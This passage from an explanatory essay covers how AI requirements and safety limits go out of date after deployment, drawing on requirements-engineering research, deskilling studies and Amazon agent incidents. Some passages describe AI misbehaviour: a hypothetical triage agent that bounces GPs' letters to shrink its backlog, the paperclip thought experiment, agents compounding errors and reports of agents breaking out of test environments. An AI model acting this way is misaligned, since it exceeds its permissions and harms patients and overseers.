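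Applied to Rekognition, these views would lead to a search for the right threshold, a ban on police use, or a negotiated standard such as equal error rates across racial groups. Dobbe and colleagues think none of the three is enough alone. They borrow the idea of a *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. If they were equal, a tiny improvement in one would make it the better option. A hospital that can't decide between faster sorting and fuller reasons would probably still be undecided if the software became one second faster.

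Because calculation cannot settle a hard choice, Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to be able to object at every stage. During design, they can challenge what the system will represent, and abandoning the project should remain possible. During training, developers have to agree on how to divide their effort between checking the system against its specification and checking how it works in practice. During use, people need *exit*, a real chance to withdraw, and *voice*, a way to make proposals that the organisation considers.

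Exit is little use to a patient who needs the only specialist in the area, or to someone whose face is already in a police database. Voice is more useful to them, but collecting objections does not settle which should prevail, and the organisation usually controls the channel for raising them. The framework is conceptual, and Dobbe and colleagues do not test whether it leads to better decisions. It has one clear advantage for comparing goals over time, which is that objections raised during design record what people wanted before they got used to the system.

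A better design can sometimes remove the need to choose. Dobbe and colleagues cite Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel on *moral overload*, in which no available option fully satisfies all of people's values, so designers have to look beyond the usual options. New software that scored 8 for speed and 8 for accurate reasons would score 8 at both hospitals by both the earlier and the later goals, higher than any figure in the table.

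### Tests for a legitimate change of goals

Where no such design exists, the organisation has to decide whether to accept the change in people's goals. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Judging a change's legitimacy by its content would require choosing between the earlier and later goals, which is the original problem. Most proposed tests are therefore based on how the change came about.

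One test is whether people endorse the change after reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives some support for prompting that reflection, citing consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences after being asked to consider trade-offs. But stability doesn't show that a preference is sound, since a committed conspiracy theorist's preferences are also stable. Answers can also depend on how the question is worded. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Hospital A could get different answers from GPs depending on whether it reminds them of the long waits they used to face or of the wrong decisions they used to catch.

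People may also endorse a situation because they have stopped hoping for anything better. Philosophers call such preferences *adaptive*. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach must be sour. GPs who say they no longer want reasons may similarly have given up on getting them. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars who similarly argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and care. But adapting can also be sensible, as when a GP stops wanting a personal phone call about every referral after seeing how much of consultants' time it would take.

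Another test is whether the goals changed without manipulation. This test identifies the problem in Bob's case, but not in the case of the GPs who gave up, because nobody set out to change what they wanted. An organisation can partly check for manipulation by asking whether the developer trained the system to raise users' satisfaction or engagement. The test also requires distinguishing manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and a training course that shows GPs only the software's successes is a borderline case.

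One advantage of consent is that people can give it before the system influences them. But they may be unable to foresee what they will come to value, and their earlier consent can conflict with their later wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her earlier consent cannot settle which request the assistant should follow, because the dispute is about whether her earlier wishes should have authority over her later ones. In a hospital, consent may also come from the wrong people. GPs can agree to do without explanations for their own convenience, but they cannot accept a higher risk of a missed cancer on their patients' behalf.

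A change in goals is reversible if people could return to the old arrangement and the old goals. Reversibility limits the damage from a wrong judgement and gives people who dislike the change a way back. It is a weaker test of legitimacy. Bob could stop watching conspiracy theories at any time but doesn't want to, and few people would object to someone learning to read even though it is hard to unlearn. A reversible change can also gradually become irreversible, for example if the consultants who knew how to write useful reasons retire.

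Applying any of these tests requires evidence collected over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for long-term studies that track users' values alongside their conversations with chatbots. The controlled trials it describes lasted three to twelve weeks and involved individual chatbot users. An organisation whose goals shift over a year would have to collect much of its own evidence.

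Hospital A could do this by giving a randomly chosen half of its GPs reasons again for three months. If those GPs read the reasons, catch more wrong decisions and object when the hospital takes the reasons away, their apparent indifference was probably resignation, and the hospital should give more weight to the earlier goals. If they ignore the reasons and catch no more errors than the other GPs, the hospital has better grounds for accepting the later goals.

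## How requirements engineering models goals that change

If Hospital A accepts that its GPs no longer want reasons for each decision, someone has to rewrite the requirements and decide what the software should now do. In the relation K, S ⊢ R, domain assumptions (K) and a specification (S) together guarantee the requirements (R). This relation is of little help with the rewriting because it makes every requirement compulsory and has no term for change. Later formulations let more things vary, starting with which requirements a system has to satisfy.

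### Goals, preferences and defeasible reasoning

Jureta, Mylopoulos and Faulkner (2008), in *Revisiting the Core Ontology and Problem in Requirements Engineering*, argued that Zave and Jackson's account leaves out some of what stakeholders tell engineers. People convey beliefs, desires, intentions and preferences, and engineers need to keep these apart. In the simplified notation that Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) use in *Superintelligence Safety*, the engineers' task is to find P such that

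K, P |~ G, Q, A

For the hospital, the symbols might stand for the following:

- K is the domain assumptions, such as GPs describing warning signs in their letters.
- P is the *plans*, the tasks that people or software will carry out.
- G is the *goals*, conditions that either hold or don't, such as every letter receiving a decision.
- Q is the *softgoals* and *quality constraints*. A softgoal, such as "GPs can easily follow the decisions", has no clear threshold. A quality constraint has one, such as a written reason in 95% of replies.
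- A is the *attitudes*, which include stakeholders' preferences and which requirements they regard as optional.

*A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a paper on misunderstandings about requirements, notes that people "satisfice" softgoals, or meet them well enough, because stakeholders don't clearly agree on how to achieve them. Kaindl and Ferdigg add that stakeholders don't normally supply ready-made quality constraints, and that deriving these from softgoals is a key part of the work. A hospital can therefore revise a quality constraint many times while the softgoal it was derived from stays the same.

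Plans also cover more than a specification does. Jureta, Borgida and colleagues' modelling language *Techne*, which builds on these ideas, allows tasks that remain entirely the stakeholders' responsibility. Rereading the routine pile would be one of the hospital's plans, but the number of mistakes the nurse finds would still be an assumption.

The symbol |~ stands for *defeasible* consequence, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. In a strict proof, adding a premise never removes anything already proved. Suppose the hospital learns that nobody rereads the routine pile in August. This contradicts the assumption that a nurse rereads it every day, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that no patient ever waits. The engineers would have to notice the conflict, delete the old assumption and start again. With defeasible reasoning, they can treat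 the daily rereading as what normally happens, and the news about August overturns the conclusion that patients are safe.

Kaindl and Ferdigg report that the change came about because strict proof is unrealistic in practice. However, it makes safety requirements harder to audit, because "normally" leaves room for exceptions that nobody has listed, while a strict proof commits the hospital to an unqualified statement that an auditor can check.

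Techne also handles requirements that conflict. An online music service may want a high bitrate and a short delay before a song starts, but be unable to have both. Techne separates a model containing such conflicts into conflict-free alternatives, discards any that omit a compulsory requirement, and compares the rest by the optional and preferred requirements they satisfy.

Researchers disagree about whether optional requirements belong in the problem. Suppose two specifications both meet the hospital's limit of 1 in 200, and one also gives GPs reasons, which the hospital regards as optional. By Zave and Jackson's standard, both are solutions and neither is better. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, points out that engineers can check whether a specification satisfies R by examining it alone, but must compare it with others to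 tell whether it is the best. He concludes that the problem of finding the best specification is not a special case of Zave and Jackson's problem.

Chopra argued in 2012 that the label "optional" is useful only while people are deciding what to build. Once the engineers decide that the system will provide reasons, their proof has to cover that requirement like any other. He uses the term *designated set* for the requirements that engineers commit to. Each argument seems right about a different stage of a project, but Chopra's matters more after deployment. If the hospital still lists reasons as optional, a later update could remove them without violating any compulsory requirement.

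Like the older relation, these formulations do not distinguish new wishes from old ones that people have only just mentioned. Jureta (2017) looks back on the 2008 work in *What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering* and describes a goal in a model as a record of a desire someone has expressed. Such a record need not show when the desire began.

### Requirements about other requirements

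An *adaptive system* detects when it is failing to meet its requirements and adjusts its own behaviour. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues introduced the *awareness requirement* in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems* to specify what such a system should monitor. An awareness requirement concerns the success or failure of another requirement, or the truth of a domain assumption, while the system is running. They give examples for an ambulance dispatch system.

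| What the awareness requirement covers | Example |
|---|---|
| A domain assumption | Communication networks work on 99% of the occasions when staff take an emergency call |
| A success rate | Ambulances arrive within 10 minutes 60% of the time and within 15 minutes 80% of the time, measured daily |
| A trend | The monthly success rate for avoiding unnecessary extra ambulances does not fall twice in a row |
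| A time limit between two tasks | Staff record an ambulance's arrival within 10 minutes of informing its driver |
| Another awareness requirement | Searches of the call database meet their weekly 95% target in three weeks out of four |

The hospital's trigger for re-evaluation is the nurse catching fewer than 90% of the software's mistakes two months in a row. This is close to an awareness requirement about a domain assumption, but it is much harder to monitor than a communication network. The software can record each letter the nurse moves to the urgent pile, but not the ones the nurse missed, so a second person would have to reread a sample of the letters to find those.

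*Evolution requirements* specify how to respond to a problem that awareness requirements detect. In *Requirements-Driven Software Evolution*, Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues write them as rules that relax, strengthen or replace another requirement when a stated condition holds. In one example, a meeting scheduler's success rate in collecting participants' timetables must not fall two weeks in a row. If it does, the rule changes the limit to three weeks in a row, but at most once every three months. If the rule has already been used in that time, the scheduler warns the IT support staff instead. Souza and colleagues distinguish such rules from *reconfiguration*, which changes a setting, such as how many participants must reply before the system picks a date, without changing the requirements.

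They tested the rules on a simulation based on the London Ambulance Service's failed computer dispatch system. In one run, staff could not register an emergency call. The rules first made the system try again after five seconds. When that failed too, the rules switched off automatic detection of the caller's location so that staff had to enter it by hand, and the simulation then reported success. The test shows that the rules take effect in the intended order, but not that they would help real ambulances arrive sooner.

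Kaindl and Ferdigg describe how Jureta and other researchers later combined the two ideas in a *configurable specification*. It consists of several configurations, each meeting the original conditions for a solution, and evolution requirements for switching between them when an awareness requirement fails. The hospital could prepare a second configuration for a less careful nurse.

| Situation | Urgent letters that the software marks | Remaining urgent letters that the nurse finds | Patients who wait too long, out of 2,000 |
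|---|---|---|---|
| Normal configuration, careful nurse | 95% | 90% | 10 |
| Normal configuration, less careful nurse | 95% | 50% | 50 |
| Second configuration, less careful nurse | 99% | 50% | 10 |

Switching to the second configuration keeps the limit of 1 in 200. But software that marks more of the urgent letters will usually mark more of the non-urgent ones too, so booking staff may run out of appointments within 14 days. The hospital would need to check separately for each configuration the assumption that there are enough appointments.

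A different rule could relax the limit to 1 in 40 after the same failure. If the rule is written down in advance, people can challenge the condition and the new limit before any patient is affected. The danger is that the standard then drops automatically when the system performs poorly.

Souza and colleagues acknowledge that a system can switch to a new requirement automatically only if developers have already implemented it. Evolution requirements therefore cover only changes that somebody foresaw, such as a nurse becoming less careful. They would not help a hospital whose GPs unexpectedly stopped wanting reasons.

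### Solving a changed goal model again

When nobody has foreseen a change, engineers can edit the model of what people want and calculate a new solution. Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues (2016) developed a tool for this in *Requirements Evolution and Evolution Requirements with Constrained Goal Models*. A *constrained goal model* breaks each requirement into smaller goals, tasks and domain assumptions, often with several alternatives. Engineers can add constraints, such as a rule that two tasks exclude each other. They can also enter working times, costs, a penalty for each task and a reward for each optional requirement. The tool searches for the best *realisation*, a choice of alternatives that satisfies every compulsory requirement and every constraint.

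The example is again a meeting scheduler. Scheduling the meeting is compulsory, while low cost, minimal effort, speed and a good-quality schedule are optional. The model has more than 20 realisations. The best one collects timetables from a shared calendar and chooses the time automatically.

Nguyen and colleagues then revise the model so that someone has to set up the calendar and participants have to fill it in. The organisation can no longer free a room by cancelling a less important meeting, and anyone who books a local room has to register it. They also change how the meeting is confirmed or cancelled. The old realisation no longer works because it omits the new calendar tasks and has no valid way to book a room.

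The best replacement depends on what the organisation wants to minimise. Nguyen and colleagues define two measures of departure from the old solution:

familiarity cost = existing elements whose use has changed + new elements in use

change effort = tasks in use now that were not in use before

Dropping an existing task increases the familiarity cost but not the change effort. The tool solved the revised model three times, once to find the best realisation regardless of the old one and once for each of these two measures.

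| What the tool minimised | Solution | Tasks not in use before | Penalties minus rewards (lower is better) | Working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties minus rewards, then time, then cost | Email participants, schedule by hand, register a local room | 4 | −65 | 4 hours | €0 |
| Familiarity cost | Keep the calendar and automatic scheduling, register a local room | 4 | −50 | 3.5 hours | €0 |
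| Change effort | Keep the calendar and automatic scheduling, use a partner institution's room | 3 | −50 | 3.5 hours | €80 |

The new calendar tasks carry such high penalties that the first solution abandons the calendar. It takes half an hour longer and does not meet the optional requirement of minimal effort, yet it has the best overall score. It needs as many new tasks as the second solution but discards the automatic scheduling that people already use. The third solution avoids one task by spending €80 on a room. If the organisation has to pay that for every meeting, the saving will not last long. Engineers can prevent such results by giving tasks different weights or by including cost among the things to minimise.

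Each calculation took less than a tenth of a second, so speed is not an obstacle for models of this size. However, Nguyen and colleagues evaluated only this example and variants of it, and they list larger case studies as future work.

The example also changes less than the term "requirements evolution" suggests, because the compulsory requirement and the four optional ones stay the same and only the ways of meeting them differ. The new calendar tasks may correct an earlier oversight, since the original model assumed that participants used the calendar. Nguyen and colleagues say only that the model has changed "for some reasons". The method could also handle a new aim, but people would first have to decide that they had one and enter it in the model.

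How engineers classify a safety requirement determines whether the tool can sacrifice it. The first solution sacrificed the minimal-effort requirement because it was optional. If the hospital entered its 1-in-200 limit as an optional requirement with a large reward, the tool could sacrifice that too whenever the alternatives scored well enough. If the limit were compulsory, the tool would reject every solution that broke it and report when none remained.

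### Whether a system can change its own requirements

Chopra denies that adaptive systems change their requirements. Engineers reason about requirements before they build the system, and he regards what researchers call the system's "goals" as a program that specifies what its planning software should pursue. When the system switches goals, the program is working as designed, and the stakeholders still want what they wanted before.

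He shows that the older relation can describe such switching. Engineers prepare several pairs of assumptions and specifications, each of which satisfies the same requirement:

K₁, S₁ ⊢ R

K₂, S₂ ⊢ R

A controller checks which assumptions currently hold and runs the matching specification. The hospital's two configurations have this form, with R fixed at 1 in 200.

Chopra also covers requirements that depend on conditions. If stakeholders want R₁ in normal operation and R₂ in an emergency, their complete requirement is "R₁ normally and R₂ in an emergency", which never changes. He proves that a system built this way is equivalent to one that only switches specifications, because engineers can add "normal operation" or "emergency" to the assumptions.

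Chopra's argument is a useful way to read an evolution requirement. If a hospital promises 1 in 200 but automatically relaxes this to 1 in 40 after two bad months, its complete requirement has allowed 1 in 40 from the first day, and anyone assessing its safety should judge it on that basis. On Chopra's argument, the people who approved the rule also remain responsible, because the software did not decide to accept more risk.

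Chopra goes too far in calling it absurd for a system to reason about its own requirements. That view was reasonable for software built to a fixed specification, but a language model can read the hospital's requirements, detect that two of them conflict and draft a revision. The draft becomes a requirement only if people with the authority to adopt it do so, so Chopra's distinction between what a system represents and what stakeholders want still holds. His claim that a system cannot adapt to a contingency "it was not built to handle" is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because their developers do not list in advance the situations the models can handle.

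### Goals that an AI system forms for itself

In a 2019 paper, Kaindl and Ferdigg approached the subject from the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such a system is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the world into paperclips. Kaindl and Ferdigg regard the instruction as a badly specified requirement, and argue that this kind of AI safety is a problem for requirements engineering.

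*A Never-Ending Story* argues that more precise language would not stop a system from misunderstanding its specification. Even a specification in formal logic has to connect its terms to real objects, and a system could misunderstand what counts as a paperclip. The paper gives a similar example from Zave and Jackson, in which one speaker writes a formal rule that only students enrol in courses. When the other speaker doubts that this is true, the first replies that it is what "student" means.

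Kaindl and Ferdigg expect existing methods to handle limits on what a system can do, such as restricting its contact with the outside world, because engineers can write these as ordinary constraints. Shaping the system's goals is harder. In Jureta's formulation and its adaptive successor, all the goals belong to stakeholders. Other methods assign goals to software agents, but only at the design stage. None of these methods covers a system that creates goals while running. Kaindl and Ferdigg therefore call for a theory that includes both the stakeholders' goals and the system's, requires the two to be aligned, and allows the system to change its own goals.

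For a less dramatic example, suppose the hospital asks an AI agent to keep the backlog of unsorted letters below 50. The agent might adopt the intermediate goal of receiving fewer letters and start returning any with missing details to the GP. The backlog would shrink, but some patients with warning signs would wait longer. No stakeholder asked for fewer letters, and a list of configurations prepared in advance would probably not include this one.

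Chopra could reply that the agent's new goal is only part of how the program works, and that the hospital needs a better specification, such as a rule against the agent returning letters without approval. That would fix this case, but to prove K, S ⊢ R, engineers would have to show that the requirement holds whatever intermediate goals the agent adopts, and they cannot list all of those. Kaindl and Ferdigg were right that this is a gap, but closing it may require a stronger proof about the specification more than a new kind of requirement.

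The 2019 paper does not supply the new formulation. Kaindl and Ferdigg restated the argument in a workshop paper, *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*. In the abstract of the journal version, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2023) still described the extended requirements problem as something researchers might have to define. The 2026 method by Bennaceur and colleagues addresses a different problem because it leaves every revision to engineers.

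### What reviews of the field cover

Most research on requirements for AI concerns what engineers do before a system exists. *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?* (Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) maps 126 studies published up to July 2023, the earliest from 2017. It groups the studies by topic, and a study could count under more than one.

| Topic | Studies, out of 126 |
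|---|---|
| Analysing requirements | 104 |
| Eliciting requirements from stakeholders | 87 |
| Specifying requirements | 77 |
| Validating requirements | 53 |
| Practical considerations | 22 |
| The requirements process | 16 |
| Tools | 4 |
| Fundamentals, such as definitions | 4 |

Habiba and colleagues used a classification that places managing changes to requirements under practical considerations. The 22 studies in that category did not concentrate on change, and the review describes them as dealing with explanations, ethical guidelines and quality characteristics. Only eight of the 126 studies applied existing goal-oriented methods, which include Techne and constrained goal models, to AI.

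The counts do not show exactly how many studies follow requirements after deployment, because the studies are grouped by activity rather than by stage in a system's life. A study of requirements analysis could include a system already in use. Habiba and colleagues also searched only for titles that contained "requirement" or "requirements" together with a term for AI, then followed references from the papers they found. They may have missed research that monitors deployed models without describing the work as requirements engineering.

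The evidence behind the proposed methods is also limited. Of the 126 studies, 74 propose a solution, while 11 report personal experience. Habiba and colleagues found more new studies than the three earlier reviews they compare with theirs, which covered 27, 32 and 35, but these studies still provide little evidence about what happens to requirements once people depend on a system. The search also ended before organisations began to use AI agents widely, so the review does not cover any later research on goals that such agents form in use.

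## How safety requirements go out of date when work around the system changes

When the nurse at the referral hospital began to miss half of the software's mistakes, too many patients waited too long, even though the software still met its specification. A growing number of cases can also make an old limit on software errors too lenient. If both changes happen, their effects multiply.

### How to calculate the limit

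Suppose a company uses an AI system to process 10,000 cases a year. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) Its safety requirement is that, on average, no more than one harmful error a year gets past the staff who check the output. Let N be the number of cases, e the share that the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that staff catch, and L the number of uncaught errors that the company tolerates. The requirement holds if

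N × e × (1 − c) ≤ L

so the highest error rate that the company can accept is

e = L / (N × (1 − c))

If staff catch 90% of errors, this comes to 1/(10,000 × 0.1), or 1 in 1,000. The company puts that figure in its contract, and the developer delivers a system that meets it. The system makes ten errors a year, and staff catch nine.

Some time later, the company processes 30,000 cases a year and staff catch only 50% of errors. The limit should now be 1/(30,000 × 0.5), or 1 in 15,000, which is fifteen times stricter. The extra cases account for a factor of three and the weaker checking for a factor of five, because staff now miss 50% of errors instead of 10%.

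| Situation | Cases a year | Errors that staff catch | Highest acceptable error rate | Uncaught errors a year if the system still gets 1 in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| More cases | 30,000 | 90% | 1 in 3,000 | 3 |
| Weaker checking | 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 5 |
| Both | 30,000 | 50% | 1 in 15,000 | 15 |

The company still wants no more than one uncaught error a year, so only the limit of 1 in 1,000 is out of date. Strictly speaking, that limit belongs to the specification, but organisations often call such a limit a safety requirement, and developers test against it.

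The limit also depends on whether the tolerated number, L, is set as a yearly total or as a rate per case. If the company had tolerated one uncaught error per 10,000 cases instead of one per year, 30,000 cases would allow three, and the limit would be 1 in 5,000. The referral hospital's standard of 1 in 200 patients is also a rate, so growth alone would not make its limit too lenient. A rate suits harms that fall on the person whose case it is, while a yearly total makes more sense where every failure affects the same people, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant.

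The formula depends on the errors that staff miss, so a small decline in very good checking matters a lot. If the catch rate falls from 99% to 98%, the number of uncaught errors doubles, just as it does when the rate falls from 90% to 80%.

A stricter limit also takes more evidence to support. By a standard statistical rule, if a test of n cases finds no errors, we can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. The company would therefore need 3,000 error-free cases to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, but 45,000 to support 1 in 15,000. It would take eighteen months to handle that many cases, even at the higher volume. The system might already meet the stricter limit, but the company could not confirm this from the old test results.

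The terms can also affect each other. If managers respond to gains by raising targets without hiring more checkers, the catch rate may fall because each checker has more work.

### Checking work that a system has already done

People may check less well once they have seen a system's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and deliberately made them wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in a clinic.

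Another experiment measured something closer to the catch rate in the formula. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The share of these cancers they missed rose from 29% to 61%, which would roughly halve the acceptable error rate. An organisation that estimated its catch rate from staff working alone would have set the limit too high from the first day.

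Training does not necessarily prevent this. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI course, those given deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Sánchez treats all three results as preliminary signals and contrasts them with the reassuring result of a much larger trial. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women, AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than with the usual two readers (1.76). The trial tested readers and AI together, so it measured the cancers that both missed, which are what a safety requirement is about. Readers may have caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, but if so, other gains made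 up for it. The result applies to the workload and staffing in the trial, and a screening programme that later gave each reader far more mammograms would need new evidence.

### Whether people lose skill

The catch rate could fall further if people lose the ability to do the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the doctor had AI help. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

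Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study does not establish that AI caused the fall. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might have caused the fall. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. In the same months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below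 the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors' lost skill may have made AI look more helpful than it was, but a change in patients would also lower detection rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate is imprecise, so it does not rule out a moderate loss.

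Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone, but that would not help a hospital that intends to keep its AI. Neither study measured how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors caught, so neither gives a value for c.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how checking changes, following an AI system for planning radiotherapy through its first year at a North American hospital group. The study had 42 participants and included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. Planning became 15% faster, and the plans got slightly better. But one dosimetrist, who designs radiation doses, used to draft three or four plans by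 hand and now often stopped at one or two. A senior doctor reported that he less often had a gut feeling that something was wrong.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. Staff were more careful with unusual cases, and some doctors ignored the AI's plan for these. A few staff practised planning without the AI, and one made sure to plan at least one treatment a week that way.

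The evidence is mostly self-reported, and there was no comparison hospital. The researchers also changed the system during the year by adding a display of colleagues' decisions and reasons. They measured no rise in errors, although participants in one workshop recalled near misses. The hospital could hardly have detected weaker checking from its figures for speed and plan quality, because those would look good as long as the AI's plans were good.

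The study also suggests that organisations may overlook the domain assumption that staff can take over if the system fails. One dosimetrist said she would struggle to keep up with the caseload without the AI. Faster planning had allowed the hospital to treat more patients, so during an outage staff would work more slowly and have more to do than before the hospital adopted the AI.

### Wider use and new permissions

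The formula gives every uncaught error the same weight, which stops being reasonable when an organisation gives a system more power to act. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne says a mistake can do much more damage once an AI agent has access to data, tools and outside systems. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey, adds that an agent may follow one wrong decision with further actions that make things worse. An error that the formula counts once could then cause several kinds of damage.

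New permissions can also let errors bypass the staff who check for them. Suppose the company in the example lets its system act immediately on a fifth of its cases. The system still makes ten errors a year, but two now take effect before anyone checks them. Staff catch 90% of the other eight, leaving 0.8. Uncaught errors therefore rise from one a year to 2.8, although the software and the staff perform as well as before.

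Amazon's cloud division may have had an incident like this. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a cost calculator for customers was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the company's Kiro coding tool make certain changes. GeekWire reported that the division publicly disputed the newspaper's claim that its AI tools had caused outages.

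Wider use can raise the error rate itself if it brings in cases unlike those in the original tests, and staff may not notice. Sánchez describes an independent test of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals were already using. The model, made by the health software company Epic, missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard for them to work out an error rate.

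### Two explanations of how safety margins disappear

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that accidents happen when an organisation fails to enforce the constraints that keep a system safe. She treats a broken part as only one way this can happen. Whoever or whatever enforces a constraint needs accurate information about the current state of the work. In the example, the constraint is at most one uncaught error a year. If nobody measures how many errors staff miss, nobody can enforce that limit, however reliable the software is.

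Leveson uses the term *asynchronous evolution* for when one part of a system changes while related parts stay the same. One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew a different path, which produced a number too large for the software to handle. At the company in the example, sales could triple the number of cases and operations could cut checking time without either department looking at the 1 in 1,000 figure in the contract.

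Amazon gave a similar explanation for one of its outages in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

After an accident, investigators can nearly always find a constraint that nobody enforced, so past accidents are a weak test of Leveson's account. A better test would be to predict which departments will have more incidents. Without seeing any incident records, assessors could visit 60 hospital departments that use the same software and record where the workload, staffing or permissions had changed but the safety limits had not. If Leveson is right, the departments with the most of these mismatches should have more incidents over the next two years than departments that had changed just as much but had updated their limits. If the two groups have similar numbers of incidents,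 change itself may be the problem.

Leveson explains how an organisation can lose control of a hazard but says less about why the changes so often reduce safety. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied human error in industry, offered an answer in 1997. He pictured work as taking place within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third leads to accidents.

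Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to make accidents more likely. People can see the budget and feel their own tiredness, but they usually cannot tell where work becomes unsafe until they have passed that point. Each shortcut seems harmless because nothing bad happened after the last one.

Both pressures that Rasmussen described appear in the radiotherapy study. When a physicist argued for time to practise planning by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The dosimetrist who drafted fewer plans said it was tempting to accept the AI's plan because it was fast and decent. Neither remark proves that safety declined.

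Researchers could test Rasmussen's account by planting known errors in a department's work each month and recording how many the staff catch. Someone would need to remove the rest before they do harm. If Rasmussen is right, the catch rate should fall gradually, and faster in departments under more pressure to cut costs or handle more cases. A similar decline in departments with generous budgets and stable workloads would count against his account.

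The researchers could also give some staff twice as long per case for a week. If their catch rate recovered at once, lack of time would be the likely cause, and extra checking time would help. If it stayed low, they may have lost skill or come to trust the system too much, and extra time might do little.

### New limits on AI agents

Some organisations limit what agents may do so that mistakes cause less damage. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that companies were restricting agents' actions and access to systems, and deciding when a person had to intervene. It cites a survey of 500 large organisations by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

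These figures show that companies are cautious, but not that experience made them so. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish a company that gave its agents wide access and then withdrew it from one that never gave them much. Companies may also have reacted to reports of developers' agents breaking out of test environments, without having had any trouble themselves.

Amazon looks like a clearer case of a company changing its rules after incidents, though the central claim is disputed. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes a Financial Times report about an internal email from Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's online shops. According to that report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any change they made with AI. Amazon told Rogelberg there was no such requirement.

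The two sides also disagree about how far AI was to blame. Fortune reports that a document for an internal meeting originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools. It blames a user error that its systems allowed to have a broader impact than it should have. So even by Amazon's account, its systems lacked a safeguard that would have limited the damage from a mistake.

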